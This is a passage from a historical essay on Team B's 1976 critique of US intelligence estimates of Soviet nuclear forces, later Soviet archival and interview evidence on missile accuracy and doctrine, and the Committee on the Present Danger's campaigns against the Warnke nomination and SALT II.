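| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Forecasts for the next year or two were usually accurate, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. Longer-range forecasts failed because the estimators assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a satisfactory deterrent and that several hundred missiles would provide it. In the CIA chapter, Garthoff finds this reasoning hard to understand. The United States also wanted mainly to deter, yet it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs, so the estimators had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to want as many.

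Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging also applies to an even older mistake. In February 1960 the agencies thought the Soviet Union needed about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but it built 709. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, so they called the forces facing Europe and Asia "peripheral" and could not see why Moscow, with American and allied nuclear forces nearby, gave them such priority. But this mirror-imaging exaggerated Soviet interest in attacking the United States, the opposite of the bias that worried Team B. It also helps explain why Air Force analysts kept treating the Backfire as an intercontinental bomber.

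The agencies had also overestimated Soviet missile defence. In the late 1960s they described a possible Soviet deployment of up to 7,000 interceptor launchers, but the Soviet Union deployed them only around Moscow.

By the time Team B reported, the agencies had generally gone from underestimating Soviet strategic forces to overestimating them. In every year from 1974 to 1986, they expected the Soviet Union to modernise these forces faster than it did. Of seventeen weapons systems, they predicted first deployment too early for ten and too late for one. In 1972 they expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in their range for Soviet warheads was above the real number. Raising the estimates in 1976 because those from the 1960s had been too low would have made most of them less accurate.

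Garthoff thinks the earlier mistakes helped cause the later ones, because analysts who had missed one buildup were nervous about missing another. This is plausible but hard to prove, since evidence of real Soviet improvements was arriving at the same time.

### What the Kataev papers show about accuracy

Vitalii Kataev was a senior adviser to the Communist Party secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. He kept notes and copies of official documents on missile programmes, and ten boxes of his papers are now at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared these papers with declassified American estimates, histories by the Soviet organisations that designed the missiles, and his own interviews.

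In 1974 the agencies agreed that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres at best. The B Team on accuracy thought the missiles were more accurate than that, and after 1976 the estimates generally put the figure at about 400. The Soviet figures were 700 metres for the SS-17 and SS-18 and 650 for the SS-19. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and they overestimated it further after hearing from the panel. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had praised technical exchanges, including this one, as the most rewarding part of the exercise.

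The agencies made a more serious error after the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three missiles in October 1977. They estimated the CEP of the improved missiles at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 430 metres. The agencies seem to have mistaken the missiles for a new generation that they had expected in the 1980s. The first Soviet ICBMs with a CEP of 220 metres entered service in 1988, and the government decided to develop them only in 1983.

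Garthoff and Podvig disagree about whether the B Team influenced estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. Garthoff says it did not, and attributes the inflated figures of the late 1970s to tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that looked better than analysts had expected. Podvig treats the panel's challenge as one cause of the rising estimates. The two accounts may partly concern different missiles. The estimate changed from 470 to 400 metres for the first versions, while the tests Garthoff mentions were of the improved ones. The panel may well have contributed to the smaller error, on the first versions, but not to the larger one, on the improved versions.

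Podvig's evidence has limits, starting with its reliance mainly on one official's papers. The documents record a "maximum error", which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get a CEP. A CEP of 700 metres therefore corresponds to a maximum error of about 1.6 kilometres. The conversion assumes that the misses followed a regular pattern. The test missiles also flew only about 6,300 kilometres, from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, while the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres from their launch sites. Podvig did not have the data to adjust for this difference. Misses generally grow with distance, so a correction would probably make the missiles look less dangerous.

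The agencies later reached similar figures. In the early 1980s they lowered their estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, and by 1985 they had raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390. This is good support for Podvig, because the American analysts were working from flight tests and had never seen Kataev's notes.

### What the error meant for a silo

A mistake of a few hundred metres in estimating CEP, the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land, matters because one warhead's chance of destroying a silo, 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²), falls steeply as the CEP grows. Suppose R, the warhead's destructive reach, is 300 metres, every warhead works, and the attacker aims two at each of the 1,054 American silos. A silo survives only if both warheads miss, so if they succeed or fail independently, its chance of surviving is the square of its chance of surviving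 one.

| CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | At least one of two destroys it | Missiles left out of 1,054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres | 63% | 86% | about 143 |
| 400 metres | 32% | 54% | about 483 |
| 470 metres | 25% | 43% | about 599 |
| 700 metres | 12% | 22% | about 817 |

American intelligence estimated the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles at about 250 metres, but according to Soviet records it was about 400. At 250 metres, roughly one in seven American missiles would survive an attack, and a president might reasonably worry about that. At 400 metres, nearly half would survive. More than three quarters would have survived an attack with the missiles in service when Team B wrote.

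A Soviet planner could not have made up for poor accuracy by adding warheads. At a CEP of 700 metres, he would have needed sixteen warheads per silo, or nearly 17,000 in all, to match what two per silo could do at 250 metres. At the end of the 1970s, Soviet MIRVed ICBMs carried a little over 3,000. Larger warheads would have helped somewhat. On the early eight-warhead SS-18, half the warheads had a yield of one megaton and half had a yield of 0.4 megatons. If the smaller warhead has a lethal radius (R) of 300 metres, the larger has an R of about 407 metres, and two of the larger ones would destroy a silo 37 per cent of the time at a CEP of 700 metres.

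Podvig made a more realistic calculation using the actual mix of Soviet missiles and assuming 85 per cent reliability and no fratricide. In 1981 the agencies had estimated that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991, the year it dissolved. He admits that simple models like his tend to understate what an attacker can do. But the model reproduced the agencies' results when he used their figures for accuracy and explosive power, so the disagreement comes mainly from those figures.

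The records also weaken the other half of Nitze's scenario, in which a large Soviet reserve survived to threaten American cities. American estimates of the blast pressure Soviet silos could withstand ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch. The strongest silos in Kataev's papers were built for 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150. In 1978 the agencies thought about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, whereas Podvig puts the number for 1979 at about 300. Those missiles could still have devastated the United States, but the Soviet Union had much more reason to fear for its silos than Americans realised.

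The agencies eventually withdrew the warning about American silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, who had been Ford's national security adviser, noted that the United States had submarines and bombers so that losing its ICBMs would not disarm it. In early 1984 the agencies issued an estimate that reassessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which weakened the case for alarm. In the next estimate, they said the ICBMs would not be in danger until the early 1990s.

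### What Soviet planners were trying to build

An analyst can overestimate a force and still be right about its purpose, because a government could want to win a nuclear war but build poor missiles. Podvig therefore also looked at which improvements Soviet planners paid for.

He found that around 1970 Soviet officials argued bitterly, in what was later called the "small civil war", about whether to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s. Those missiles were of little use unless the Soviet Union fired first. The leadership chose MIRVed missiles in stronger silos, which could survive an attack and strike back. New missiles had to be able to launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silo. From 1977 to 1979 Soviet scientists exploded nuclear devices to test whether the missiles' electronics and warheads could withstand radiation, then spent years redesigning the parts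 that could not. The Soviet Union also built warning radars and satellites, and kept working on mobile missiles despite several failures.

These programmes suit a country that expects to be attacked, but they would also help one that expected to fight a long nuclear war. Soviet decisions about missile accuracy are better evidence of which it was. In the late 1970s Soviet designers were testing a warhead that could steer itself to its target, which would have been far more dangerous to silos. The government shelved it in 1980, at the height of the supposed window of vulnerability. Podvig thinks a leadership seeking a first-strike capability would hardly have shelved it. His argument is good for the 1970s but weaker for later years, because work on a guided warhead resumed in 1984 and the missiles of 1988 were accurate enough to threaten silos.

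The planned size of the Soviet force is also evidence against a limitless buildup. Soviet planners aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and meant to hold that level for the rest of the decade. In 1981 and 1982, US intelligence agencies expected them to have about 10,000 by 1988. Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union never caught up with the United States even in total strategic warheads. It had 6,000 in 1980, when the United States had 9,200, and 10,700 in 1990, when the United States had 12,700.

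The papers give Nitze more support on throw-weight. He had warned that the Soviet Union could use its large missiles to carry many more warheads, and Soviet planners did consider an SS-18 with as many as 38 and an SS-19 with 18. SALT II, which Nitze's allies opposed, banned extra warheads on existing missile types. Neither design went ahead, but Podvig cautions that this may be because the designers found them impractical rather than because of the treaty.

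### The interviews with Soviet officials

In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military strength with that of other countries, paid the BDM Corporation, a contractor, to interview former Soviet officers, weapons designers and defence officials. BDM compared their answers with what American analysts had believed during the Cold War. It also interviewed former American officials, including Schlesinger, Brown and Brzezinski. BDM reported the results in two volumes in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published them for the first time, with a few passages still censored, in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

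The second volume contains material from 21 Soviet witnesses, but nearly half of it comes from two of them. General Adrian Danilevich advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, and Vitalii Tsygichko was an analyst who built mathematical models of war. Kataev was also a witness, so the interviews are not entirely independent of the papers that Podvig used.

Soviet testimony contradicts Team B's central claim. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The General Staff concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. A general recalled a 1972 exercise in which briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 per cent of Soviet industry. He said that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button, and asked whether it was definitely only an exercise.

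Official ideology still held that the Soviet Union could survive and win a nuclear war, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. This undermines Team B's method as well as its conclusion, because the panel had argued that Communist rulers had to mean what they told their own officials. Soviet leaders apparently let their officers keep writing about victory long after the leadership's own studies had ruled it out.

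BDM's witnesses also attributed the buildup to the influence of the missile industry, rather than to the plan that American analysts had inferred from the number and variety of missiles. Brezhnev was ill for much of the 1970s, and after a stroke in January 1976 he did little. The heads of the missile industry gained a decisive influence over what the country bought, and they sometimes delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Several design bureaus made missiles for the same job. When someone proposed building fewer, industry officials objected that people would lose their jobs.

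However, the interviews support Team B on some points. The Soviet Union did seek superiority, above all in the number of ICBMs. The witnesses said they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead, so they had to overtake it or fall dangerously behind. They understood why Americans called heavy missiles in silos destabilising, but the Soviet Union kept building them because they were cheaper than the alternatives and its geography made submarines hard to deploy. The panel was right that Moscow did not choose its weapons according to the American theory of stability.

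The panel was also right to take pre-emption seriously. Pre-emption means striking an enemy who appears to be preparing to strike, whereas a first strike could come without any such sign. In the 1960s Soviet military leaders wanted this option because they doubted that their forces could survive an American attack. The premier, Alexei Kosygin, opposed it, and it was never official doctrine, but it remained available until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. BDM's researchers criticised American officials for coming to regard Soviet pre-emption as unlikely. In a severe crisis, American leaders might have taken steps that Soviet leaders read as preparations for war. American war plans had a similar option, so each side had some reason to fear the other.

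Nearly all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Some of their evidence came from satellite photographs, which showed that American silos had fairly thin covers and stood close together. Soviet officers reasoned that such vulnerable missiles made sense only if the Americans meant to fire first. Team B had inferred aggressive intentions from how well protected Soviet command posts were, so apparently an analyst who already expected the worst could treat either strong or weak protection as support for that view.

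All this testimony came from men describing their own careers years afterwards, and some of them disliked the industrialists they were blaming. They had an interest in presenting their plans as defensive. They also contradicted one another. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had abandoned a system that would launch missiles automatically after an attack, while several others said it was in place and ready for use in a crisis. The claim that Moscow followed a policy of no first use from the mid-1970s is hard to reconcile with the claim that pre-emption remained an option until 1980.

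Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment and had briefed Team B in 1976, commissioned the BDM study but was not entirely satisfied with its findings. In a covering memorandum he noted that its director, John Hines, had left BDM before finishing it. Marshall was also unpersuaded that the industrialists had determined the size of Soviet forces. His doubt matters because the size of the forces is better evidence of what political leaders wanted if those leaders set it themselves. Podvig reached much the same conclusion as BDM about industrial inertia, but Kataev worked in the party department that dealt with the defence industry and may have seen the industry's influence more clearly than that of other groups. The evidence that nobody expected to win a nuclear war is firmer, because it includes specific studies and comes from soldiers as well as civilians.

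### Later archival work

In "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (*Security Studies*, 2017), the American political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long draw on Warsaw Pact documents and other sources to argue that Soviet leaders never felt sure that mutual assured destruction would last. They say those leaders cared a good deal about the nuclear balance and worried that American technology might one day deprive them of the ability to retaliate. If this is right, some arms controllers exaggerated how far Moscow had accepted a stable stalemate. But it also suggests that Soviet leaders were driven by fear of losing their deterrent rather than by confidence that they could win.

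Team B had predicted that Moscow would become bolder as its forces grew. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 looks like weaker evidence for this than it did before Russian archives released Politburo minutes in the 1990s. In March 1979 the leadership refused Afghan requests for troops, partly because Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, feared that sending them would damage détente and arms control. By December the leadership was afraid of losing a client state on the Soviet border and suspected that the Afghan leader might turn to the United States. These reasons did not depend on nuclear superiority, though greater military strength may have made Soviet leaders feel freer to act on them.

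The panel thought the Soviet threat might be greatest between 1980 and 1983. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies, and its alarm peaked in late 1983. Soviet leaders would have had less reason for such an alert if they had believed the balance had shifted decisively in their favour.

### Was Team B right?

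Derek Leebaert, a historian at Georgetown University, defended the panel in *The Fifty-Year Wound* (2002). He conceded that it had made mistakes but wrote that Russian sources showed it to be "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". In 2003, Pipes said that later evidence had "totally, completely" demonstrated that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's.

Anne Cahn, the historian of Team B, had worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Carter. She said the panel's specific allegations about weapons "were all wrong". Garthoff wrote in his CIA chapter that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimates had proved mistaken.

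Leebaert and Pipes were mainly judging doctrine, and the interviews support their view that Soviet officers planned to fight a nuclear war, sought superiority and kept the option of striking first in a crisis. Cahn, by contrast, was judging the panel's claims about weapons. The panel was badly wrong about the Backfire bomber, the SS-16 missile and anti-submarine warfare, and overstated the threat each time.

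But both verdicts go too far. Leebaert's "key issues" must include whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, since Team B wrote that they seemed to have concluded they could. The interviews and the Soviet studies of 1968 and 1981 contradict Team B on this point. Leebaert also claimed that in 1976 the CIA had conceded every essential point about Soviet nuclear strategy. That year's estimate did say that Moscow was striving for forces that would leave it better placed than the United States after a war, but it did not say whether Soviet leaders thought this realistic. In the 1979 estimate, the CIA again wrote of rough parity and mutual deterrence.

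Garthoff's "virtually all" is hard to reconcile with his own chapter. He documents the low missile forecasts, which were a large part of what the panel had criticised, and calls the reasoning behind them difficult to understand. The panel was also right about the spending error. It was mostly right in its criticism of the 1960s estimates but mostly wrong in its own forecasts for the 1980s.

The best judgment written in 1976 may have been the dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau in the official estimate. The bureau wrote that Moscow was building vigorously to avoid falling behind the United States in the quality of its weapons. It doubted that Soviet leaders expected the balance to change enough over the next ten years to substantially affect their behaviour, or that they saw winning a nuclear war as a practical objective. The bureau perhaps gave too little weight to the Soviet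 wish for superiority. But it had the same secret evidence and ten-year horizon as Team B, and it came much closer to what the Soviet officers later described.

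## How the Committee on the Present Danger campaigned

Few people could read the State Department's dissent in 1976 because the whole estimate was secret, as was Team B's report. But four of the panel's ten members and advisers (Pipes, Nitze, Foy Kohler and William Van Cleave) also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which could make much the same argument in public without the secret evidence.

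### From the 1950 committee to the 1976 launch

The name came from a group that James Conant, the president of Harvard, announced in December 1950 with the engineer Vannevar Bush and Tracy Voorhees, a former Under Secretary of the Army. They wanted the rearmament that Nitze had proposed that year in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper for President Harry Truman. *Will It Be a Cold War Redux* (Gupta 2021), a study from a Washington institute with Chinese funding, describes their 1951 campaign. In radio lectures on more than 500 stations, they called for American troops to return to Europe and for universal military service. The Senate approved sending four divisions, but Congress never enacted universal service. The group dissolved in 1953, after several of its leaders took posts under Eisenhower.

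The 1976 committee took its name from an earlier committee but had no organisational link to it. The Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992* identifies a closer model, a citizens' committee that had defended the Vietnam War in the 1960s. Its director, Charles Tyroler, later became the CPD's director.

Eugene Rostow, who had been Under Secretary of State under Johnson, was the main organiser. He and other hawkish Democrats had first tried to change their own party through the Coalition for a Democratic Majority, formed in 1972. He said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Eugene Rostow, 1986* (1986) that they failed and decided to recruit from both parties. On 12 March 1976 he chaired an organising lunch at a Washington club. Powerbase's *Committee on the Present Danger* lists among the guests Nitze, the former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger,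 the trade unionist Lane Kirkland and David Packard, co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard. The founders held their first official meeting in October but waited until after the election to go public because, Rostow said, they did not want people asking which candidate they supported.

The CPD's founders were drafting their first statement in December 1975, eight months before Pipes's panel met, so contrary to a common account, the CPD did not grow out of Team B. The two projects drew on the same circle of people but started independently.

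The CPD published that statement, "Common Sense and the Common Danger", on 11 November 1976, but the press took little notice. Nelson (1976), who covered the launch for the Associated Press, reported that the statement warned of a Soviet drive for dominance and called for higher military spending without naming a figure. Packard told reporters that an increase of 2 to 4 per cent a year after inflation would be enough, but Nitze thought the country needed more. Rostow said that nothing in the statement conflicted with Carter's promise to trim $5 billion to $7 billion of waste from the defence budget.

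### Members and money

The CPD's members joined by invitation, and most were public figures. Its founding board had 141 members. The board included Dean Rusk, who had been Secretary of State under Kennedy and Johnson, and three former Treasury secretaries. Matthew Ridgway, Lyman Lemnitzer and Maxwell Taylor were retired generals, and Elmo Zumwalt had commanded the Navy. Other members were the novelist Saul Bellow, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the teachers' union leader Albert Shanker and the heads of Prudential Insurance and Reader's Digest.

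A well-known person's place on the CPD's board is weak evidence of how far they agreed with Nitze. The board included both William Colby, who had resisted an outside review of the estimates when he ran the CIA, and Edward Teller, who had pressed for one. Robert Mulliken, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, let both the CPD and the Federation of American Scientists use his name, though the two groups were usually on opposite sides.

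At the launch, the treasurer said the CPD had raised about $75,000 from 40 contributors, much of it from its own executive committee. Packard provided the start-up grant, according to the International Relations Center's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), a critical profile that draws on Jerry Sanders's history of the committee, *Peddlers of Crisis* (1983). By 1984 the CPD had a $300,000 budget and 1,100 contributors, who gave less than $300 each on average. It accepted no more than $10,000 a year from any one source.

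That limit is hard to reconcile with the profile's figure for Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to the Mellon fortune who sat on the board. Two Scaife foundations and a family trust gave the CPD $300,000 by 1981, but $10,000 from each in every calendar year from 1976 would have come to only $180,000. The limit may have come later, or the CPD may not have applied it to foundations. Either way, the Scaife family mattered much more in the early years than the average gift in 1984 suggests. But *Citizen Scaife*, an article on his giving, reports that he supported virtually every significant conservative defence programme in the country, so his money cannot explain why the CPD became better known than the others.

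The CPD also had more resources than its budget shows. Its members volunteered their time, and a former Cabinet officer could get a meeting or a newspaper column that would have been hard to buy.

### How it reached the public and officials

The CPD mainly produced pamphlets. Pipes wrote "What Is the Soviet Union Up To?", which came out in April 1977 and received wide and favourable coverage in newspapers and on television. Powerbase partly attributes this coverage to the leaks about Team B, which had put the subject in the news since the CPD's quiet launch in November. The CPD had a mailing list of 14,000, including 900 journalists. It printed its reports without bibliographies and kept the research material at its Washington office, where anyone could see it, so few readers outside Washington could have checked the figures.

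The committee also commissioned opinion polls, according to a Hoover Institution article on the collection. It published one, "Public Attitudes on SALT II", on 15 March 1979. Carter and Brezhnev did not sign the treaty until June, so respondents were judging a description of an unfinished agreement, and their answers would have depended greatly on how the pollsters worded it.

Rostow testified for the CPD before the Senate Budget Committee on 1 March 1978. Sympathetic publications also spread the CPD's arguments. That June the Journal of Civil Defense (1978) printed an article that attacked the administration's defence budget, compared the mood in Washington with that of the 1930s, and quoted the CPD's founding statement.

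The CPD gave some of its briefings to organisations that could pass its message on. In January 1979 it briefed representatives of military associations, and on 9 March Pipes, Zumwalt and Nitze spoke to representatives of women's organisations.

CPD members also had unusual access to the officials they were attacking. Carter invited Rostow, Nitze and others to the White House on 4 August 1977. In his diary, quoted in *The Nitze Scenario*, he called the meeting unpleasant and wrote that his guests "insinuated that we were on the verge of catastrophe". Later that month Harold Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, whom the CPD had once invited to join, met Nitze and Zumwalt. Nitze argued that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties would be very different from one with the numbers reversed, and that American decisions would differ too. Brown replied that both were catastrophes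 and that nobody could estimate casualties that precisely. They still agreed that Nitze and the Pentagon would separately analyse how a long nuclear exchange would end and compare their results.

### The attempt to stop Warnke

By then the hawks had lost one fight with Carter. In early February 1977 he nominated Paul Warnke to direct the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and to lead the SALT delegation. Hawkish Democrats were already angry about Carter's appointments. Gupta writes that Carter chose none of the 53 people the CPD had suggested for senior posts. *The Warnke Nomination* (1977), from the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report, attributes a similar complaint to the Coalition for a Democratic Majority, which said its favourites had received 3 of 50 positions. The two groups shared so many members that these may be two versions of the same complaint. Nitze was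 among those left out. Brown later recalled that he suggested Nitze for a senior Pentagon post and that Carter refused because his meeting with Nitze the summer before had gone badly.

The CPD opposed Warnke, but it was three months old and other groups did much of the campaigning against him. The Coalition prepared an anonymous memorandum accusing him of favouring unilateral disarmament. One passage quoted his proposal for American restraint with thirteen ellipses, omitting its six-month time limits. A Republican aide sent copies to senators on White House stationery, which he said he was using up. Richard Viguerie, who raised money by post for conservative causes, organised a mailing of 500,000 letters. About 80 prominent people, including McGeorge Bundy and CPD board member Colby, endorsed Warnke's integrity and ability.

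The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had jurisdiction over the nomination. Senators Henry Jackson and Sam Nunn, both Democrats, wanted the more hawkish Armed Services Committee to question Warnke as well, and it questioned him for two days. He performed so well that some committed opponents called him brilliant. Their main charge was that he had changed his views to get the job, and Rostow opposed him for the same reason.

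The charge had some substance. Jackson asked Warnke to show where his earlier writings had foreshadowed what he was now saying. Warnke cited his 1972 testimony but left out a comma. In the transcript, he had said there was no purpose in "a numerical superiority, which is not translatable into" military or political power. The comma makes this a claim that a lead in numbers is never useful, while without it the sentence rejects only a lead that cannot be turned into such power. Warnke answered that he had been speaking aloud and that the comma should not have been in the transcript.

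Nitze, the leading witness against Warnke, testified before the Foreign Relations Committee on behalf of the Coalition. He said Warnke had opposed almost every new American strategic weapon, and in answer to one question he seemed to say that he was a better American than Warnke. He later blamed the remark on mishearing. He also conceded several times that Warnke's past statements would not complicate Warnke's work as a negotiator, which weakened the case for rejecting him. The F.A.S. Public Interest Report noted that Nitze had once faced similar treatment. In 1963 members of the Armed Services Committee attacked him for suggesting that the United Nations might control American nuclear bombers, and he answered that the idea came from a speech billed as putting forward "grand fallacies".

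On 9 March 1977 the Senate confirmed Warnke as negotiator by 58 votes to 40 and as director of the agency by 70 to 29, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41* and *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 42*. The first vote mattered more for the future because a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and 40 had just rejected the man who would negotiate it. The greater opposition to Warnke as negotiator suggests that some senators were worried mainly about the treaty to come.

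The vote was still an imperfect forecast. Senator Alan Cranston had lined up a majority for Warnke early, so opponents expected to lose and could protest without defeating his nomination. In 1978 Carter won 68 votes for each of the two Panama Canal treaties, enough for ratification, despite a strong conservative campaign against them. The hawks may have gained more lasting influence from the second set of hearings, which established that the Armed Services Committee could examine arms control for itself.

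### The case against SALT II

The CPD did not oppose every proposal for a treaty. In March 1977 Cyrus Vance went to Moscow with a plan to cut Soviet heavy missiles. Rostow called it a promising beginning, although the CPD had reservations about some of its terms. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly rejected the plan, and the administration returned to more modest limits. Rostow took that change as proof that Carter wanted an agreement too much.

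From July 1977 the CPD criticised the terms of SALT II as they emerged. It published most in 1979. Five days after the March poll, it issued a pamphlet disputing the government's official case for the treaty. Another pamphlet, "Is SALT II a Fair Deal for the United States?", appeared in May, three weeks before the signing. "Why the Soviet Union Wants SALT II" followed in September, while the Senate was considering the treaty.

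Nitze set out much of the argument in a speech in Chicago in December 1978. The treaty would let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large missiles, a type the United States did not have. Both countries could have 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, but the Americans would have only 550 before the treaty expired at the end of 1985, because their new MX missile would not be ready. By then, he said, the Soviet Union might be able to destroy 90 per cent of American ICBMs with a third of its own MIRVed ICBMs. Rostow added that the treaty counted launchers when it should have counted warheads and their destructive power, and that it left out the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe and Japan.

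These objections differ in strength. The heavy missiles were a real inequality in the treaty, but the gap between 820 and 550 came from the American production schedule. The 90 per cent figure was much too high, judging by the Soviet records that Podvig studied. Rostow's point about launchers was fair but incomplete, because the treaty also limited the warheads on each type of missile. Vance pressed Nitze on this in June 1979, asking whether it wasn't useful to limit the SS-18 to ten warheads. Nitze said the Soviets probably would not load more than ten before the treaty expired anyway, though Soviet planners had considered it.

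Nitze's broadest objection was that senators who had approved a treaty would feel safe and refuse to pay for new weapons, as he thought they had after 1972. The administration instead expected a treaty to make it easier to win votes for modernising American forces.

Rostow said the CPD asked the Senate to send the treaty back to the president for changes on four or five points. Nitze had told Carter in March 1977 that deep cuts in Soviet throw-weight were not negotiable for the foreseeable future. If Nitze was right, a Senate that insisted on those cuts would have had no treaty for years, much as if it had rejected the treaty outright.

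Other groups took the case to a mass audience. The American Security Council, a conservative defence lobby, made a film called *The SALT Syndrome*, and its *The United States and SALT* (1979) is an extract from that film. One speaker says that "euphoria sets in" after a treaty and that Congress then stops voting for weapons, which was Nitze's argument in simpler words. According to the International Relations Center, the council and two other conservative organisations to which CPD members belonged spent almost $4 million against SALT II, about thirteen times the CPD's budget for 1984.

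By the end of 1979 the treaty was short of votes. *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history of the general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, puts its support at about 55 senators. Rowny also recalled that the Armed Services Committee wanted more than a dozen serious errors corrected. Rostow said that the CPD had counted the votes itself before the invasion of Afghanistan and warned Vance that the treaty would fail, and that Vance replied that reasonable men could differ about the numbers. Both Rowny and Rostow were opponents of the treaty speaking years later, and senators undecided in the autumn might have voted either way. The shortage of votes alone doesn't show how much the campaign contributed to it.

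### The lobbies on the other side

The arms controllers had organisations of their own. The American Committee on East-West Accord began informally in 1974 and received its charter in 1977. Its founders included George Kennan and Jerome Wiesner, and it brought together business people, academics and former politicians. It supported SALT but put much of its effort into promoting trade with the Soviet Union, which it expected to strengthen détente. It also produced a film about what a nuclear war would do to daily life.

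The Federation of American Scientists had 7,000 members in 1977 and was licensed to lobby. The Heritage Foundation's *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 3* reports that the Coalition for a New Foreign and Military Policy, launched in May 1976, said it united more than 40 religious, peace, labour and social action organisations. The CPD was much smaller than either, but its members were better known to the senators it wanted to persuade.

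The CPD's budget was probably only modestly larger than that of a single opposing group. The Heritage Foundation's *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 1*, a study hostile to such groups, gives one group's expected budget for 1980 as $117,410. The CPD's 1984 budget was worth about $240,000 in 1980 prices, roughly twice as much. The $4 million from the conservative groups was far larger than either budget.

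But supporters of the treaty also had the executive branch on their side. In the spring of 1979, Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* described Brzezinski and Brown making speeches for SALT II on successive days in Chicago and New York. A president could command more attention than any private lobby, so the CPD was not facing weak opposition. Its advantage was that it could repeat one argument for three years, while Carter's officials also had to negotiate with Moscow and defend every concession.

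### Members in the Reagan administration

The CPD's members did much better under Ronald Reagan, who had joined in 1979. Forty-six of them advised his transition team. Published counts of those who took posts in his first administration range from about 30 to 33, largely because some include Reagan himself. The International Relations Center names 33 people including Reagan, which leaves 32 appointees. Of these, 21 held executive or diplomatic posts and 11 sat only on advisory or oversight boards. Powerbase gives 32 including Reagan. Gupta writes of "as many as 30" senior national security officials, which is too high for that category.

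| Area | CPD members and their posts |
|---|---|
| White House | Richard Allen, national security adviser; Richard Pipes and Geoffrey Kemp, National Security Council staff; Martin Anderson, domestic policy |
| Intelligence | William Casey, Director of Central Intelligence |
| State Department and diplomacy | George Shultz, Secretary of State from 1982; James Buckley, under secretary; Jeane Kirkpatrick and Kenneth Adelman, United Nations; Max Kampelman, European security conference; Michael Novak, human rights; Robert Strausz-Hupé, Turkey |
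| Defense Department | Fred Iklé, under secretary; Richard Perle, assistant secretary; John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy; Richard Stilwell and Amoretta Hoeber, deputy posts |
| Arms control | Eugene Rostow, agency director; Joseph Douglass, assistant director; Paul Nitze, negotiator on medium-range missiles |
| Energy | Edward Noble, Synthetic Fuels Corporation |
| Advisory and oversight boards | Eleven members, eight of them on the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board |

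The board in the last row, which Carter had abolished, had proposed the Team B exercise. The arms-control posts were the most relevant to the CPD's old quarrel. Rostow now ran the agency that Warnke had run, and Nitze was again negotiating with the Soviet Union.

The total still exaggerates the CPD's role as a route into office. Only 15 of the 32 appointees were on its founding board or executive committee. The other 17 joined later, and some may have done so because membership had become normal for Republican defence experts. Reagan accepted membership but took no active part, and his appointments did not satisfy the committee. In March 1982 it published a pamphlet on whether his defence programme was adequate, and it was disappointed when he chose to observe SALT II's limits without ratifying the treaty. The committee closed in 1992, though later groups have revived the name, including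 one formed in 2019 to campaign against China.

### Public education or alarm

The CPD said its purpose was to help a national discussion of foreign and security policy. In the 1986 interview, Rostow said the Vietnam War had broken a bipartisan agreement dating from Truman's presidency. He said the committee wanted to restore that agreement by explaining Soviet expansion to the public.

The Committee's membership was bipartisan. Rostow, Nitze, Kirkland and Rusk were all Democrats, and much of the founding leadership had served Democratic presidents. But its members had come together because they rejected détente, so its pamphlets presented one side of the argument. The Committee also went beyond educating the public when it opposed a nominee and asked the Senate to send back a treaty.

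In *Peddlers of Crisis*, Sanders argued that the CPD had manufactured a crisis. He wrote that people as well connected as its members normally persuade one another in private, and that they turned to mass campaigns because they had lost the argument inside the government. He traced the pattern to 1950, when, in his view, the first committee invented a military threat because its members feared Western Europe would drift into neutrality.

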